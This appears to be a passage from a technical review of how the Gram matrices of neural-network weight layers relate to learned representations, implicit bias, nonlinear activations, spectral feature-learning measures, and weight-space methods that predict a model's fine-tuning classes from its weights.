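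Representational similarity analysis compares two networks by correlating their representational similarity matrices (RSMs), which are tables of similarities or, as here, distances between activations. During the random walks, the correlations fluctuated unpredictably whenever one or both networks were task-agnostic, whether or not the two computed the same function. Correlations between task-specific networks stayed constant, but they weren't perfect between the two minimum-norm classes because each class has its own RSM.

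The researchers also fitted a linear decoder to the activations at the start of a walk and kept it fixed. Its error rose quickly, although the network's predictions on the training data never changed. They relate this to representational drift in neuroscience, where recorded activity changes over time while behaviour stays stable. The Gram matrix would be more robust than a fixed decoder to rotations of the hidden layer, which break the decoder but leave W1^T W1 the same.

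### The same freedom in ReLU networks

In a ReLU network, Q is guaranteed to preserve the function only if it reorders the hidden units or multiplies them by positive factors. But there are other ways to change a ReLU network's weights without changing its function.

Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU units on MNIST, starting from small weights. They then adjusted it until its activations on 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while requiring that its predicted class stay the same for every training image. This shows that a network's activations can change a great deal without changing how it classifies the training images. The original and adjusted networks don't necessarily compute the same function, however, because their output values can differ even when their predicted classes match, and their predictions on new images can differ too.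 The researchers didn't measure how much W1^T W1 changed.

Changes that preserve the function exactly are more useful for that question. To see how they affect the Gram matrices, we can write W1^T W1 as the sum of w w^T over hidden units, where w is the vector of a unit's incoming weights. Similarly, W2 W2^T is the sum of a a^T, where a is the vector of the unit's outgoing weights.

| Change | Effect on W1^T W1 | Effect on W2 W2^T |
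|---|---|---|
| Multiply a unit's incoming weights by α and divide its outgoing weights by α | w w^T becomes α² w w^T | a a^T becomes a a^T/α² |
| Duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies | w w^T doubles | a a^T halves |
| Add an idle unit with no outgoing weights | Adds w w^T, for any w | None |
| Add weights on unobserved inputs | Changes the entries that involve those inputs | None |

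Rescaling or duplicating every unit in the same way changes only the overall size of W1^T W1, not its pattern. Idle units are a bigger problem because they can change the pattern too. By adding enough of them, we can add any positive semidefinite matrix to W1^T W1 without changing the network's predictions. We can also change the weights on inputs that are always zero in the training data, such as the edge pixels that are black in every MNIST image, but this preserves the predictions only on data where those inputs are also zero.

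### What noise selects

If so many representations can support the same function, we need to explain why trained networks often have representations that reflect the task, and why different networks often resemble each other. Braun and colleagues suggest that task-specific representations have an advantage, and test which advantages could favour them.

In a linear network, the error on new data depends only on the function W2 W1, so it is the same for all networks that compute that function. Better generalisation therefore can't explain why a network has one Gram matrix rather than another that gives the same function. The paper proves that the optimal solutions with the lowest error on a second dataset still include task-agnostic ones.

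Robustness to noisy inputs fails for the same reason. If we add independent noise of variance σ² to every input coordinate, the expected loss rises by

(σ²/2) |W2 W1|²

This favours least-squares solutions, because they have the smallest function, but it doesn't constrain their hidden layers.

Noise in the weights is different. Noise in W2 affects the output more if the hidden activations are large, and noise in W1 affects it more if the weights in W2 are large. With suitably scaled noise in each layer, the expected loss over n training examples rises by

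(1/2n) (|W1 X|² + |W2|² + constant)

Only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise this sum, so robustness to weight noise selects an RSM that the data determine. If the noise in the two layers has other variances, the RSM keeps its pattern and only its scale changes. (A caption in the short conference version credits minimum weight-norm solutions with the best robustness to weight noise, but the proof in the full paper supports the version given here.)

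In the task with examples A and B, |W1 X|² + |W2|² is 4 for a minimum representation-norm solution, 5 for a minimum weight-norm solution, and 206 for the solution in which the hidden activations of A and B are almost parallel.

The researchers ran similar tests on ReLU networks trained on MNIST from eight random starts. Without noise, none of the four changes increased the test error. Noise in the images increased the error more in networks with added weights on unobserved pixels than in the original networks. Rescaling the networks or adding idle or duplicated units did not change the effect of image noise, but each made noise in the weights increase the error more. Duplicated units had the smallest effect of these three because the noise in the copies partly averages out.

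These results agree with the linear theory, but the researchers compared trained networks only with versions they deliberately made larger or less economical. The results don't show that the trained networks are as robust as possible, or that robustness is the reason for their representations.

### How far training supplies the bias

Braun and colleagues do not settle how training arrives at a particular solution. Training does not usually involve adding noise to the weights, but weight decay directly penalises the sum of squared weights. In the two-item task this sum is 8 for the balanced solution and at least 12 for the others in the table, so weak weight decay favours the balanced one.

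Weight decay also keeps the function-preserving changes in ReLU networks from altering the Gram matrices. It shrinks the weights of idle units and the weights on unobserved inputs to zero, and it makes each unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors equal in length. It allows duplicated units, but the split with the smallest weight norm divides a unit's incoming and outgoing weights by √2, which leaves both Gram matrices unchanged. This doesn't prove that a ReLU network has only one minimum-norm solution, so two networks trained with weight decay could still have different Gram matrices for other reasons.

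Without weight decay, the bias is less reliable. Gradient descent never changes the first-layer weights on an input that is always zero, so those entries of W1^T W1 keep their random starting values. If the starting weights are small, these entries are small and a linear network stays close to balance. Neither is true if the starting weights are large and random.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, studied what this means for two independently trained networks. They used a linear autoencoder, in which an encoder E maps the input x to a narrow hidden layer and a decoder W reconstructs x as W E x. They compared the hidden activations of two runs using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is the cosine similarity of the two RSMs computed after subtracting each run's mean activation. CKA is 1 if the centred RSMs are proportional and lower otherwise.

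Gradient flow conserves C = E E^T − W^T W, which is the balance between the layers with the opposite sign. The best reconstruction has strength 1 in every direction that the network keeps. An eigenvalue λ of C therefore leads to an eigenvalue of

(λ + √(λ² + 4)) / 2

in the encoder's Gram matrix E^T E. For example, if C has eigenvalues 2 and −2, then E^T E ends up with 2.41 and 0.41. The network reproduces both directions equally well, but its encoder stretches them very differently, and the difference comes entirely from the starting weights.

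Two runs with independent random starting weights will almost never have matching values of C. Shi and colleagues prove that if both runs reach the best reconstruction under gradient flow, their CKA is below 1 with probability one. That alone would allow a CKA of 0.9999, but they also bound the probability that CKA comes very close to 1. The bound doesn't depend on the amount of training data, so more data can't remove the disagreement. Weight decay can remove it, because it gives all the best solutions for one dataset the same RSM. Tied weights, where W is forced to equal E^T, can also remove it.

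In the experiments, two runs counted as agreeing if their CKA was at least 0.99. Without weight decay, none of 48 pairs agreed at any finite sample size, and none of 500 pairs agreed with unlimited data. With weight decay, tied weights or small starting weights, runs agreed reliably from 4,096 training examples onwards. Without any of these three, runs still came to agree on which directions the hidden layer represents as the data increased. In this model, the data determine which directions have nonzero eigenvalues in E^T E, and the starting weights can determine how large those eigenvalues are.

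The evidence from nonlinear networks is mixed. Shi and colleagues trained image classifiers that end in two linear layers with nine hidden values between them, and compared those values across runs. When they trained the two layers with an approximation of gradient flow, the inherited imbalance made the distances between examples differ more across runs, as the theory predicts. Momentum made the effect about five times as large and created an imbalance even in layers that started balanced. Weight decay removed the extra variation across runs.

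Despite this disagreement, all 96 pairs of runs without weight decay agreed on which examples were each other's nearest neighbours when trained on 250,000 images. The researchers had predicted that they often wouldn't. Ordinary training can therefore produce similar representations without weight decay, but it doesn't reliably determine the sizes of the eigenvalues.

### Gram matrices that affect only learning

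Two linear networks that compute the same function but have different Gram matrices can behave differently when we train them further, because the Gram matrices affect how quickly each network corrects its errors.

In *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, Ger and Barak (2026) found the same effect in recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence by feeding their hidden state back in at each step. In their simplest model, four vectors determine all the weights. m maps the input to the hidden state, z maps the hidden state to the output, and u and v form the recurrent weight matrix u v^T.

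If the network is linear, its output depends only on four inner products, or overlaps: z·m, z·u, v·m and v·u. Ger and Barak call these "loss-visible". The other six (m·u, z·v and the squared lengths of the four vectors) are "loss-invisible" because they don't affect the output or the loss.

If W1 has columns m and u, and W2 has rows z and v, the visible overlaps are the entries of W2 W1, and the invisible overlaps are the entries of the Gram matrices W1^T W1 and W2 W2^T. In this network, the loss depends on neither Gram matrix, but both affect how the visible overlaps change during training.

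To demonstrate this, Ger and Barak built two networks with the same visible overlaps but different values of m·u and |u|². The networks gave identical outputs, even when noise was added to their inputs. When both then learned to smooth a noisy signal, their outputs diverged, and one network's loss stayed on a plateau that the other's never reached. Ger and Barak suggest using learning to detect differences in connectivity that recordings of behaviour can't reveal. They also describe the two networks' hidden activity as indistinguishable. This is true of its coordinates along m and u, but not of the RSM, which depends on m·u and |u|².

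In the linear network, the invisible overlaps don't store information about past training under ordinary gradient descent. When Ger and Barak trained a network on one task, then another, then the first again, all ten overlaps returned to their earlier values. They returned because the conservation law for W2^T W2 − W1 W1^T also holds here.

The conservation law did not hold when the training targets contained random noise, or when the network was trained with the Adam optimiser. With noisy targets, the visible overlaps stayed nearly constant while |u|² gradually fell. Noise in training can therefore shrink a network's weights without weight decay, which is another possible source of the bias towards minimum-norm solutions.

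Making the network nonlinear changes which overlaps affect its output. Ger and Barak used an S-shaped activation function and assumed very many hidden units with normally distributed weights. Under these conditions, the overlaps m·u, |m|² and |u|² affect the output because they determine how close the units are to their maximum activity. The network's function therefore depends on the network input Gram, and only the entries of W2 W2^T still have no effect on the output.

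These entries can preserve a record of earlier training. The researchers took ten pairs of identical networks and trained one of each pair to remember the sign of the latest input pulse and the other to add up its inputs over time. They then trained all 20 on the same third task. After they added a little noise to the overlaps, a classifier could identify from the invisible ones which task a network had learned first, but it did no better than chance with the visible ones. The researchers simulated these networks with their equations for the ten overlaps, so the experiment shows that W2 W2^T can retain such a record in the idealised model, but not how often it does so in networks trained in practice.

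## What nonlinear activations and real data add that the Gram matrix omits

Rotating a layer's outputs leaves W^T W unchanged, but if an activation function follows, the rotation can change how similar the hidden activations are.

### One Gram matrix, several representations

The table compares four ReLU layers by their hidden activations for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). W^T W is the identity in the first three and very close to it in the last.

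| W | Activations for (1, 0) | Activations for (0, 1) | RSM, first row | RSM, second row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Rotation by 45 degrees | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0.71) | 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Rotation by 180 degrees | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Thousands of small random rows | About half the units on | About half the units on | 0.5, 0.16 | 0.16, 0.5 |

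Without the ReLU, all four RSMs would be the identity. The 45-degree rotation maps the second input to (−0.71, 0.71), which is perpendicular to the first input's (0.71, 0.71). The ReLU sets the −0.71 to zero, which raises the inner product from 0 to 0.5. After the 180-degree rotation, no unit receives a positive value, so the layer outputs only zeros.

For the last layer, the Gram matrix is enough when there are very many hidden units with normally distributed weights. Rotating such a layer produces another of the same kind and hardly changes the RSM. Ger and Barak assumed such a layer in their nonlinear model, but training can break this assumption by making hidden units specialise.

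The effect also depends on the activation function. With tanh, the off-diagonal entries stay at zero for the first three layers. The diagonal entries are 0.58 for the identity and the 180-degree rotation, and 0.74 for the 45-degree rotation.

In practice, training may not need to adjust the starting orientation much, since Cha and colleagues' networks performed about as well when trained without the rotational part of the gradient.

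### The same weights on different data

The data can change the RSM even in a linear layer with fixed weights. Suppose W1^T W1 has eigenvalues 3 and 1, as in the balanced network from earlier, and the inputs vary independently along its two eigenvectors. Each RSM eigenvalue divided by the number of examples is then an eigenvalue of W1^T W1 times the input variance along its eigenvector. The participation ratio, the square of the sum of the RSM's eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, estimates how many dimensions the activations occupy.

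| Input variances | RSM eigenvalues per example | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 3, 1 | 1.6 |
| 1, 3 | 3, 3 | 2 |
| 1, 9 | 3, 9 | 1.6 |
| 1, 0.01 | 3, 0.01 | 1.01 |

In the third row, the hidden representation is dominated by the direction that the layer amplifies less. The same weights can therefore produce a representation dominated by either direction or by neither.

The Gram matrix W^T W doesn't include the input data. In a linear layer, we can correct for this if we know the covariance of the inputs, but in a ReLU layer the covariance isn't enough. For example, negating the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) changes neither their covariance nor X^T W^T W X, but a ReLU layer with W = I then outputs zero for both.

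### Inputs on a curved surface

*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino, 2025) studies inputs that vary continuously. Each input encodes two angles as (cos θ1, sin θ1, cos θ2, sin θ2), so the inputs lie on a torus. The network has to decide which half of the circle each angle is in and combine the two answers with a logical operation such as XOR, which is true if exactly one answer is true.

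The pullback metric measures how the hidden activations respond to small changes in the angles. For a linear layer with weight matrix W, it is JᵀWᵀWJ, where J holds the derivatives of the inputs with respect to the angles.

J^T W^T W J

The diagonal entries give the squared speed at which the activations move as each angle changes, and the off-diagonal entry shows whether the two angles move them in similar directions. The formula is the same as that for the RSM, with J in place of X. For a tanh layer it becomes

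J^T W^T D W J

where D is a diagonal matrix that holds the squared slope of each unit's tanh at that input. Nordio's equations for ReLU networks contain matrices of a similar form.

A hidden unit whose only nonzero weight is a 2 on sin θ1 illustrates what D adds. The two halves of the circle meet at 0 degrees, and the middle of one half is at 90 degrees.

| θ1 | Squared speed, linear unit | Squared speed, tanh unit |
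|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 4 | 4 |
| 45 degrees | 2 | 0.09 |
| 90 degrees | 0 | 0 |

Both units have the same W^T W, but the tanh unit's output barely changes with the angle except near the boundary, so it turns a continuous angle into something close to a yes-or-no answer. Brandon and colleagues found this pattern in trained tanh networks. The hidden layer stretched the torus near the boundaries of the two input angles, whereas the network's output was most sensitive near the boundaries of the logical operation. We therefore can't expect to tell from the first layer's W^T W which operation the network computes.

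The Gram matrix was still informative about which inputs the network used. In networks with 100 hidden units trained on XOR, small starting weights led to a sparse, low-rank W^T W with almost no weight on the two cosines, which are irrelevant to this task. Large starting weights left the columns of W nearly perpendicular, as in an untrained layer. When the training data omitted part of the torus, only the networks with small starting weights gave correct answers there. They were also more robust to noise that moved inputs off the torus, because they ignored many irrelevant directions. Noise in the angles affected both kinds of network equally.

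This case favours the Gram matrix because the four inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the data don't distort the comparison between the inputs.

### The activation function shapes the weights

The activation function also affects which weights training finds. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, trained networks with one hidden layer to sort four random clusters of inputs into two classes of two clusters each. In tanh networks, the similarities between hidden activations came to reflect the class labels, while ReLU networks kept more of the similarities between the inputs. As training went on, the ReLU activations made it easier to divide the clusters in ways unrelated to the labels, and the tanh activations made it harder.

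The explanation lies in how a hidden unit's incoming weights w change during a training step. The change is proportional to

sum over examples of ε_i f'(w·x_i) x_i

where ε_i is the example's error multiplied by the unit's output weight, and f' is the slope of the activation function. In a linear network the slope is always 1, so every unit moves along the same line, x1 + x2 − x3 − x4, where x1 and x2 are the cluster centres of one class and x3 and x4 those of the other.

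A ReLU has slope zero when it is off. If a ReLU unit starts out responding to one cluster but not the other, it moves only towards the cluster it responds to, so the initial difference grows. A tanh unit has a small slope where it already responds strongly, so it moves more towards the cluster it responds to less, and the difference shrinks.

Alleman and colleagues tested this explanation by capping the ReLU at 1, so that its slope is also zero for large inputs. The capped ReLU networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting the ReLU so that it was linear around the origin had only a modest effect.

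The representations also depended on how the inputs were arranged. When the clusters were at the corners of a square and opposite corners had the same label, neither tanh nor ReLU networks could represent the labels cleanly in a single hidden layer. As the classes became easier to separate with a straight line, the tanh representations switched to the geometry of the labels after a small change, while the ReLU representations shifted gradually. Much noisier training inputs made the tanh representations more like the ReLU ones. The difference between the activation functions also appeared in convolutional networks trained on photographs, although its size varied.

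In an idealised version of the task, the four cluster centres are perpendicular and have length 1. If every tanh unit lines up with x1 + x2 − x3 − x4 or its opposite, W^T W has a single nonzero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector separates the classes. If each ReLU unit instead specialises in one cluster, with equal numbers for each, W^T W is a multiple of the identity in the space spanned by the four centres. A wide layer of random weights gives nearly the same matrix in that space, so W^T W there can look the same whether every unit has specialised or none has learned anything. The hidden activations distinguish the two cases, because the cosine between activations for different clusters is 0 in the specialised layer and about 0.32 in the random one.

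### Small changes in large matrices

Even when W^T W changes, the size of the change can be misleading. If a layer has n inputs, n outputs and random weights with variance 1/n, its weight matrix has a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of about √n. Suppose training then adds a rank-one matrix u v^T, where u and v have length 1. This update has a Frobenius norm of 1 and a spectral norm (the most it can stretch any unit vector) of 1.

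If the activations entering the layer have entries of about size 1, the vector h has length about √n, and so does W h. If h points along v, the update adds another vector of length √n to the output, so the output changes by as much as its own size. But relative to the whole matrix, the change becomes smaller as the layer gets wider:

| Width n | Relative change in W | Relative change in W^T W |
|---|---|---|
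| 100 | 10% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1.2% |

(The last column assumes that u and v are unrelated to the starting weights.) A random update of the same Frobenius norm would barely affect the activations, because it spreads its effect over all directions. But a gradient step is concentrated on the activations that the layer receives, because the gradient for one example is (grad_z L) h^T.

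In *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023) recommend controlling the spectral norm. They show that representations change substantially at every width if the spectral norms of both the weights and their updates scale as √(outputs/inputs), which is 1 for a square layer. Rules based on the Frobenius norm or the size of individual weights don't guarantee such a change.

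The Gram matrix does contain the rank-one change, since v^T W^T W v doubles from about 1 to about 2. But a plot of the eigenvalues wouldn't show this, because they already ranged from 0 to about 4 before the update. The update produces an eigenvalue outside this range only if its spectral norm is greater than 1, a standard result in random matrix theory called the BBP transition. At a norm of 2, the largest eigenvalue of W^T W is about 6.25, and its eigenvector has a cosine of about 0.87 with v.

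*Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* (2025) reports a related effect in a Bayesian model with one hidden layer. When the width is proportional to the size of the training set, tiny changes in individual weights can together shift the separation between classes by a finite amount. These changes have no such effect in the infinitely wide lazy limit.

### Eigenvalues after training

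Wang, Engel and colleagues (2023) looked for such changes in trained networks in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*. They trained a two-layer tanh network with 1,000 inputs and 1,500 hidden units on 2,000 examples. The target depended mainly on one direction β in the input, plus a small term for the input's length. They compared four training methods against a lazy benchmark, a kernel machine that uses the NTK at the starting weights.

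| Training | Learning rate | Test error | Eigenvalues after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on all examples | 5 | 0.364 | Unchanged |
| Small batches | 0.1 | 0.369 | Unchanged |
| Small batches | 22 | 0.238 | One outlier |
| Adam | 0.092 | 0.211 | Heavy tail, with many large eigenvalues |
| Lazy benchmark | – | 0.319 | – |

The two networks whose eigenvalues changed beat the lazy benchmark, and the other two did worse. In the network with one outlier, the weight direction corresponding to it aligned with β. The outlier appeared only above a threshold learning rate, and the alignment was strong only when the outlier was present.

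Wang and colleagues also prove that, for a sufficiently wide hidden layer, full-batch gradient descent with a limited learning rate leaves the overall distribution of the eigenvalues of W^T W unchanged. They acknowledge that outliers could still appear, in numbers too small to affect the distribution. Their bound on the change in W, relative to the size of W, falls as one over the square root of the width. This is the same rate as in the rank-one example, so the theorem doesn't rule out a change that substantially alters the activations.

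A heavy tail isn't proof of useful learning either. One network in the study had heavy-tailed weights after training but an R² of −0.48 on test data, which is worse than always predicting the mean. In another experiment, the target depended on five directions. The leading 100 eigenvectors of W^T W overlapped with these directions more after training with Adam than with the other methods, which explains why Adam generalised better. But we can only measure this overlap if we already know the five directions.

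When BERT was fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of tweets, the size of an eigenvalue and its relevance to the task moved in opposite directions for part of the training. The largest eigenvalue of the last hidden layer's RSM first fell and then rose, while its eigenvector became more closely aligned with the labels.

### Measuring the activations instead

In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) use two measures of how much a layer's activations change between two points in training. The first is the change in "feature covariance", which is the RSM divided by the total squared size of the activations. The second is the change in the activation pattern, which records whether each ReLU unit is on or off for each example. They added the second because the first doesn't show how much the network uses its nonlinearity.

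We can compare these measures with W^T W in the ReLU layer from the start of this section, with W = I and the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1):

| Change to the layer | W^T W | Scaled RSM | On/off pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate the outputs by 45 degrees | Same | Changes | 1 of 4 entries changes |
| Double all the weights | Four times as large | Same | Same |
| Swap the two hidden units | Same | Same | All 4 entries change |
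| Add weights on a third input that is zero in both examples | Changes | Same | Same |

No measure detects every change to a network's weights, but some changes don't affect the function it computes. For example, swapping hidden units within a layer leaves the function unchanged if the next layer's weights are swapped to match.

Lyle and colleagues used both measures to study networks trained first on part of CIFAR-10 and then on all of it. They raised the learning rate again at the start of the second phase. In one version they kept rescaling the weights to their original size, and in the other they let the weights grow. The weight updates were similar in size in both versions, but both measures showed that the activations changed less in the second phase when the weights could grow. An update of a given size has less effect on larger weights, so update size alone is a poor guide to how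 much a network is learning.

Large changes in the activations don't guarantee useful features. Lyle and colleagues trained small transformers on modular addition. In one version of the architecture, a learning rate high enough to change the features was not enough for the network to generalise. The network also had to shrink the inputs to its attention layer, because their size was making it hard to train. Lyle and colleagues conclude that a network can move from one poorly generalising solution to another.

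### The geometry of classes

Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, propose a measure that takes the task into account. They treat a layer's activations for each class as a cloud of points, which they call a manifold. They then ask how few random dimensions they can project the clouds into while still being able to separate them with a linear classifier. The number of classes divided by this number of dimensions is roughly the manifold capacity. A useful approximation is

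capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D

where R is the radius of the clouds relative to the distance of their centres from the origin, and D is their effective dimension. With R = 1 and D = 10 the capacity is 0.2. Halving the radius raises it to 0.5, and halving the dimension raises it to 0.4.

The researchers trained two-layer networks on random clouds of points and varied the output scale to move from lazy to rich training. Capacity distinguished the scales better than test accuracy, the relative change in the weights, or the alignment of the NTK or the RSM with the labels. When they instead varied the quality of the initial features, the alignment of the RSM with the labels ranked the networks incorrectly.

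The comparison has two limitations for our purposes. First, the output scale is a setting that influences feature learning, not an independent measurement of it. Second, the weight measure was the relative change in Frobenius norm, |W_t − W_0| / |W_0|, which we expect to be insensitive in wide layers. The leading eigenvectors of W^T W might have done better, but the paper didn't test them.

The advantage of capacity is clearer in the recurrent networks that Chou and colleagues trained on tasks from neuroscience. An earlier study had found that weights change more during training when they start out low-rank, and had classed this training as richer. The capacity of the low-rank networks also increased more, but it started lower and ended about the same as in the other networks. A measure of how far the weights moved can't show how good the features were before training.

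Chou and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and reused their activations for CIFAR-100, which has different classes. As training became richer, accuracy on CIFAR-100 first rose and then fell sharply. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 didn't show this drop.

*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) applied a closely related measure to grokking in modular addition and two other tasks. It found that the representation improves slowly but steadily before test accuracy jumps. The last layer adapts to the training examples faster, which hides the improvement. Mallinar and colleagues' kernel machines showed the same early, hidden progress. Lyle and colleagues, like several earlier papers, instead describe grokking as a switch from lazy to rich training.

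### The choice of probe data

All of these activation measures require choosing inputs. Lyle and colleagues used training examples, and Chou and colleagues used test images. Capacity also requires class labels, and grouping the same inputs into different classes can change a network's capacity. If the chosen inputs never vary in some direction, none of these measures can detect how the layer responds to changes in that direction.

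W^T W requires no choice of dataset. It describes how a layer stretches every direction of its input, including directions that no available dataset contains. But it treats all directions as equally common, so it also includes the effect of random starting weights on inputs that never occur. We also need a record of the starting weights to tell exactly how much of W^T W came from training.

The choice between weight and activation measures often depends on what we can observe. Chou and colleagues point out that neuroscientists can record the activity of neurons but can't yet track changes in their connections precisely, so only activation measures are practical for brains. Anyone can read the weights of a published neural network, but its training data may be unavailable.

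## Predicting a model's training data from its Gram matrices

Public repositories hold over a million neural networks, most without a proper description of their training data. Weight-space learning, which treats trained networks as data, is one attempt to fill this gap. Researchers collect many networks whose training data they know, then train a second network, the metanetwork, to predict facts about that data from the weights. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang et al., 2026) traces the approach to work from around 2020 that predicted properties such as a network's performance. Weight-space learning also provides a test of Gram matrices, because if they record what training changed, a metanetwork should be able to use them for these predictions.

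### Models with a common ancestor

*Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for this task called Model Jungle. It includes several thousand image classifiers, each fine-tuned from one of four pretrained networks on 50 random classes out of the 100 in CIFAR-100. Of the four networks, ResNet is convolutional, while SupViT, MAE and DINO share a transformer architecture but differ in their pretraining. For each of the 100 classes, the metanetwork has to predict whether the classifier was fine-tuned on it. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and an accuracy of 97% means about three wrong predictions per classifier.

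A Model Tree is a set of models fine-tuned from a common ancestor. To see how much the ancestor matters, Horwitz and colleagues trained two groups of 500 small networks, each on 25 of 50 classes. The networks in the first group all started from the same weights, produced by a single pass through data from other classes. Each network in the second group started from its own random weights. A linear metanetwork reached 84.4% accuracy on the first group and 50.2%, practically chance, on the second. Adding models from three other trees to the metanetwork's training set lowered its accuracy on the first group to 72.4%.

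Part of the difficulty is that independently trained networks have their hidden units in different orders. W^T W doesn't depend on the order of a layer's outputs, so predicting from the first layer's W^T W might work across random initializations, because that layer's inputs mean the same thing in every network. The experiment didn't test this, because the linear metanetwork received the weights themselves rather than their Gram matrices.

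Many public models have close relatives. Among about 250,000 models with a known base model, over 70% belonged to family trees with at least 100 members.

### Four views of one layer

A metanetwork that reads every weight of a large layer can need over a billion parameters. ProbeX, the method of Horwitz and colleagues, instead multiplies the layer's weight matrix W by a matrix U whose columns are a few learned input vectors, called probes. The product W U contains the layer's response to each probe, and an encoder turns these responses into predictions. (Interpretability researchers also use "probe" for a classifier trained on activations.)

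Heo, Seo and Yoo (2026), in *What Linear Probes Miss*, extended this to four views in a method called MVProbe. Each view has its own 128 probes:

| View | What each probe measures |
|---|---|
| W U | How the outputs respond to a pattern of inputs |
| W^T U | How the inputs connect to a pattern of outputs |
| W^T W U | How similar each input's outgoing weights are to a mixture of other inputs' weights |
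| W W^T U | How similar each output's incoming weights are to a mixture of other outputs' weights |

The Gram views add little computation, because the metanetwork computes W^T (W U) without forming W^T W. It also standardises each response to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so no view dominates because of its scale.

Heo and colleagues justify the Gram views by proving that these views can separate matrices that W U can't. For example, with the single probe U = (1, 0), W U is 1 for both W = (1, 0) and W = (1, 1), while W^T W U is (1, 0) for the first and (1, 1) for the second. But W^T U also separates them, so the theorem doesn't show that we need a Gram matrix.

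The Gram views can't contain any information that W lacks, but they can make that information easier to use. The ResNet layer in the experiments has 256 inputs, so the responses of an enlarged ProbeX with 512 probes should determine W exactly. It still reached only 87.2% accuracy, compared with 92.2% for MVProbe. MVProbe's advantage on this layer must come from how easily the encoder can learn from the responses.

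### Subtracting the pretrained model

Shin and colleagues argue that the metanetwork should use only what fine-tuning changed. Their DSProbe subtracts the pretrained weights W0 from the fine-tuned weights W, and the pretrained Gram matrices from the fine-tuned ones, so the input-side view becomes (W^T W − W0^T W0) U. The refined version, R-DSProbe, replaces W0 with a reference matrix that starts as the average of the training models' weights and is learned along with the metanetwork.

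The table shows their results, including a rerun of MVProbe. The random matrix has the same overall size as W0.

| Method | Subtracted from W | ResNet | SupViT | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbeX with 512 probes | Nothing | 89.9% | 89.2% | 77.0% | 69.9% |
| MVProbe | Nothing | 91.1% | 92.4% | 81.2% | 77.9% |
| Control | Random matrix | 91.2% | 92.3% | 82.5% | 76.8% |
| Centring | Average of the training models | 95.4% | 95.5% | 84.8% | 77.8% |
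| DSProbe | Pretrained weights | 96.8% | 95.9% | 83.8% | 77.9% |
| R-DSProbe | Learned reference | 97.3% | 96.5% | 85.2% | 79.1% |

The researchers chose the best layer for each method separately, but this doesn't explain the improvement on ResNet. When they used the same ResNet layer for both methods in another experiment, subtracting the pretrained weights still raised accuracy from 91.7% to 96.5%.

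The size of the gain is surprising because subtracting W0 adds no information. Since (W − W0) U = W U − W0 U, and W0 U is the same for every model in the tree, the subtraction only shifts all the responses by a constant. The same is true of the Gram views. A likely reason the subtraction helps is the standardisation. If two models give responses of 101 and 102, the shared 100 makes them look almost identical, but after subtraction the responses are 1 and 2. Standardising then enlarges the differences between models instead of the part they share.

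Shin and colleagues also tested whether the metanetwork could learn the right shift. They added a constant to each response and trained it with the other parameters. On ResNet, this gave 91.1% when the constant started at zero and 96.7% when it started at the value that subtracts the average model. The starting value therefore mattered much more than whether the constant was trained.

R-DSProbe works without the pretrained model, but it requires knowing which models share one. For the three transformer trees, a standard clustering algorithm recovered the groups perfectly from the weights. Grouping mistakes would reduce accuracy, since replacing 10% of a tree's training models with models from other trees lowered it by 3.6 to 5.3 percentage points.

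### What the Gram views add

Subtraction changes all four views, so the gain from DSProbe doesn't show how much the Gram matrices contribute. Heo and colleagues compared MVProbe with a version that used only W U and W^T U. Adding the Gram views raised accuracy by 1.0 point on ResNet, 2.5 on SupViT, 1.9 on MAE and 2.3 on DINO.

Some of this improvement may come from having twice as many views. When Shin and colleagues doubled the number of views in MVProbe from four to eight without adding any new kinds of product, accuracy rose by 0.8 to 1.1 points. Having more views could therefore account for the whole improvement on ResNet, but probably not on the other three.

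They also trained metanetworks that saw only one view. The table gives the accuracy for each Gram matrix before and after subtraction:

| Gram matrix | Subtracted | ResNet | SupViT | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W^T W | Nothing | 87.47% | 90.70% | 78.26% | 72.23% |
| W^T W | Pretrained Gram matrix | 94.45% | 93.65% | 79.28% | 71.77% |
| W^T W | Learned reference's Gram matrix | 94.85% | 94.07% | 80.38% | 73.71% |
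| W W^T | Nothing | 90.69% | 89.30% | 77.84% | 72.16% |
| W W^T | Pretrained Gram matrix | 93.82% | 92.35% | 78.85% | 70.48% |
| W W^T | Learned reference's Gram matrix | 93.96% | 93.10% | 80.26% | 72.66% |

A single Gram matrix is thus enough to identify most of the training classes. It is less clear whether it works better than the weights. With nothing subtracted, W U alone scored 68.3% on DINO, below both Gram matrices, but Shin and colleagues didn't standardise its responses as they did for the Gram matrices. In the ablation by Heo and colleagues, W U scored 74.2% on DINO, above both Gram matrices.

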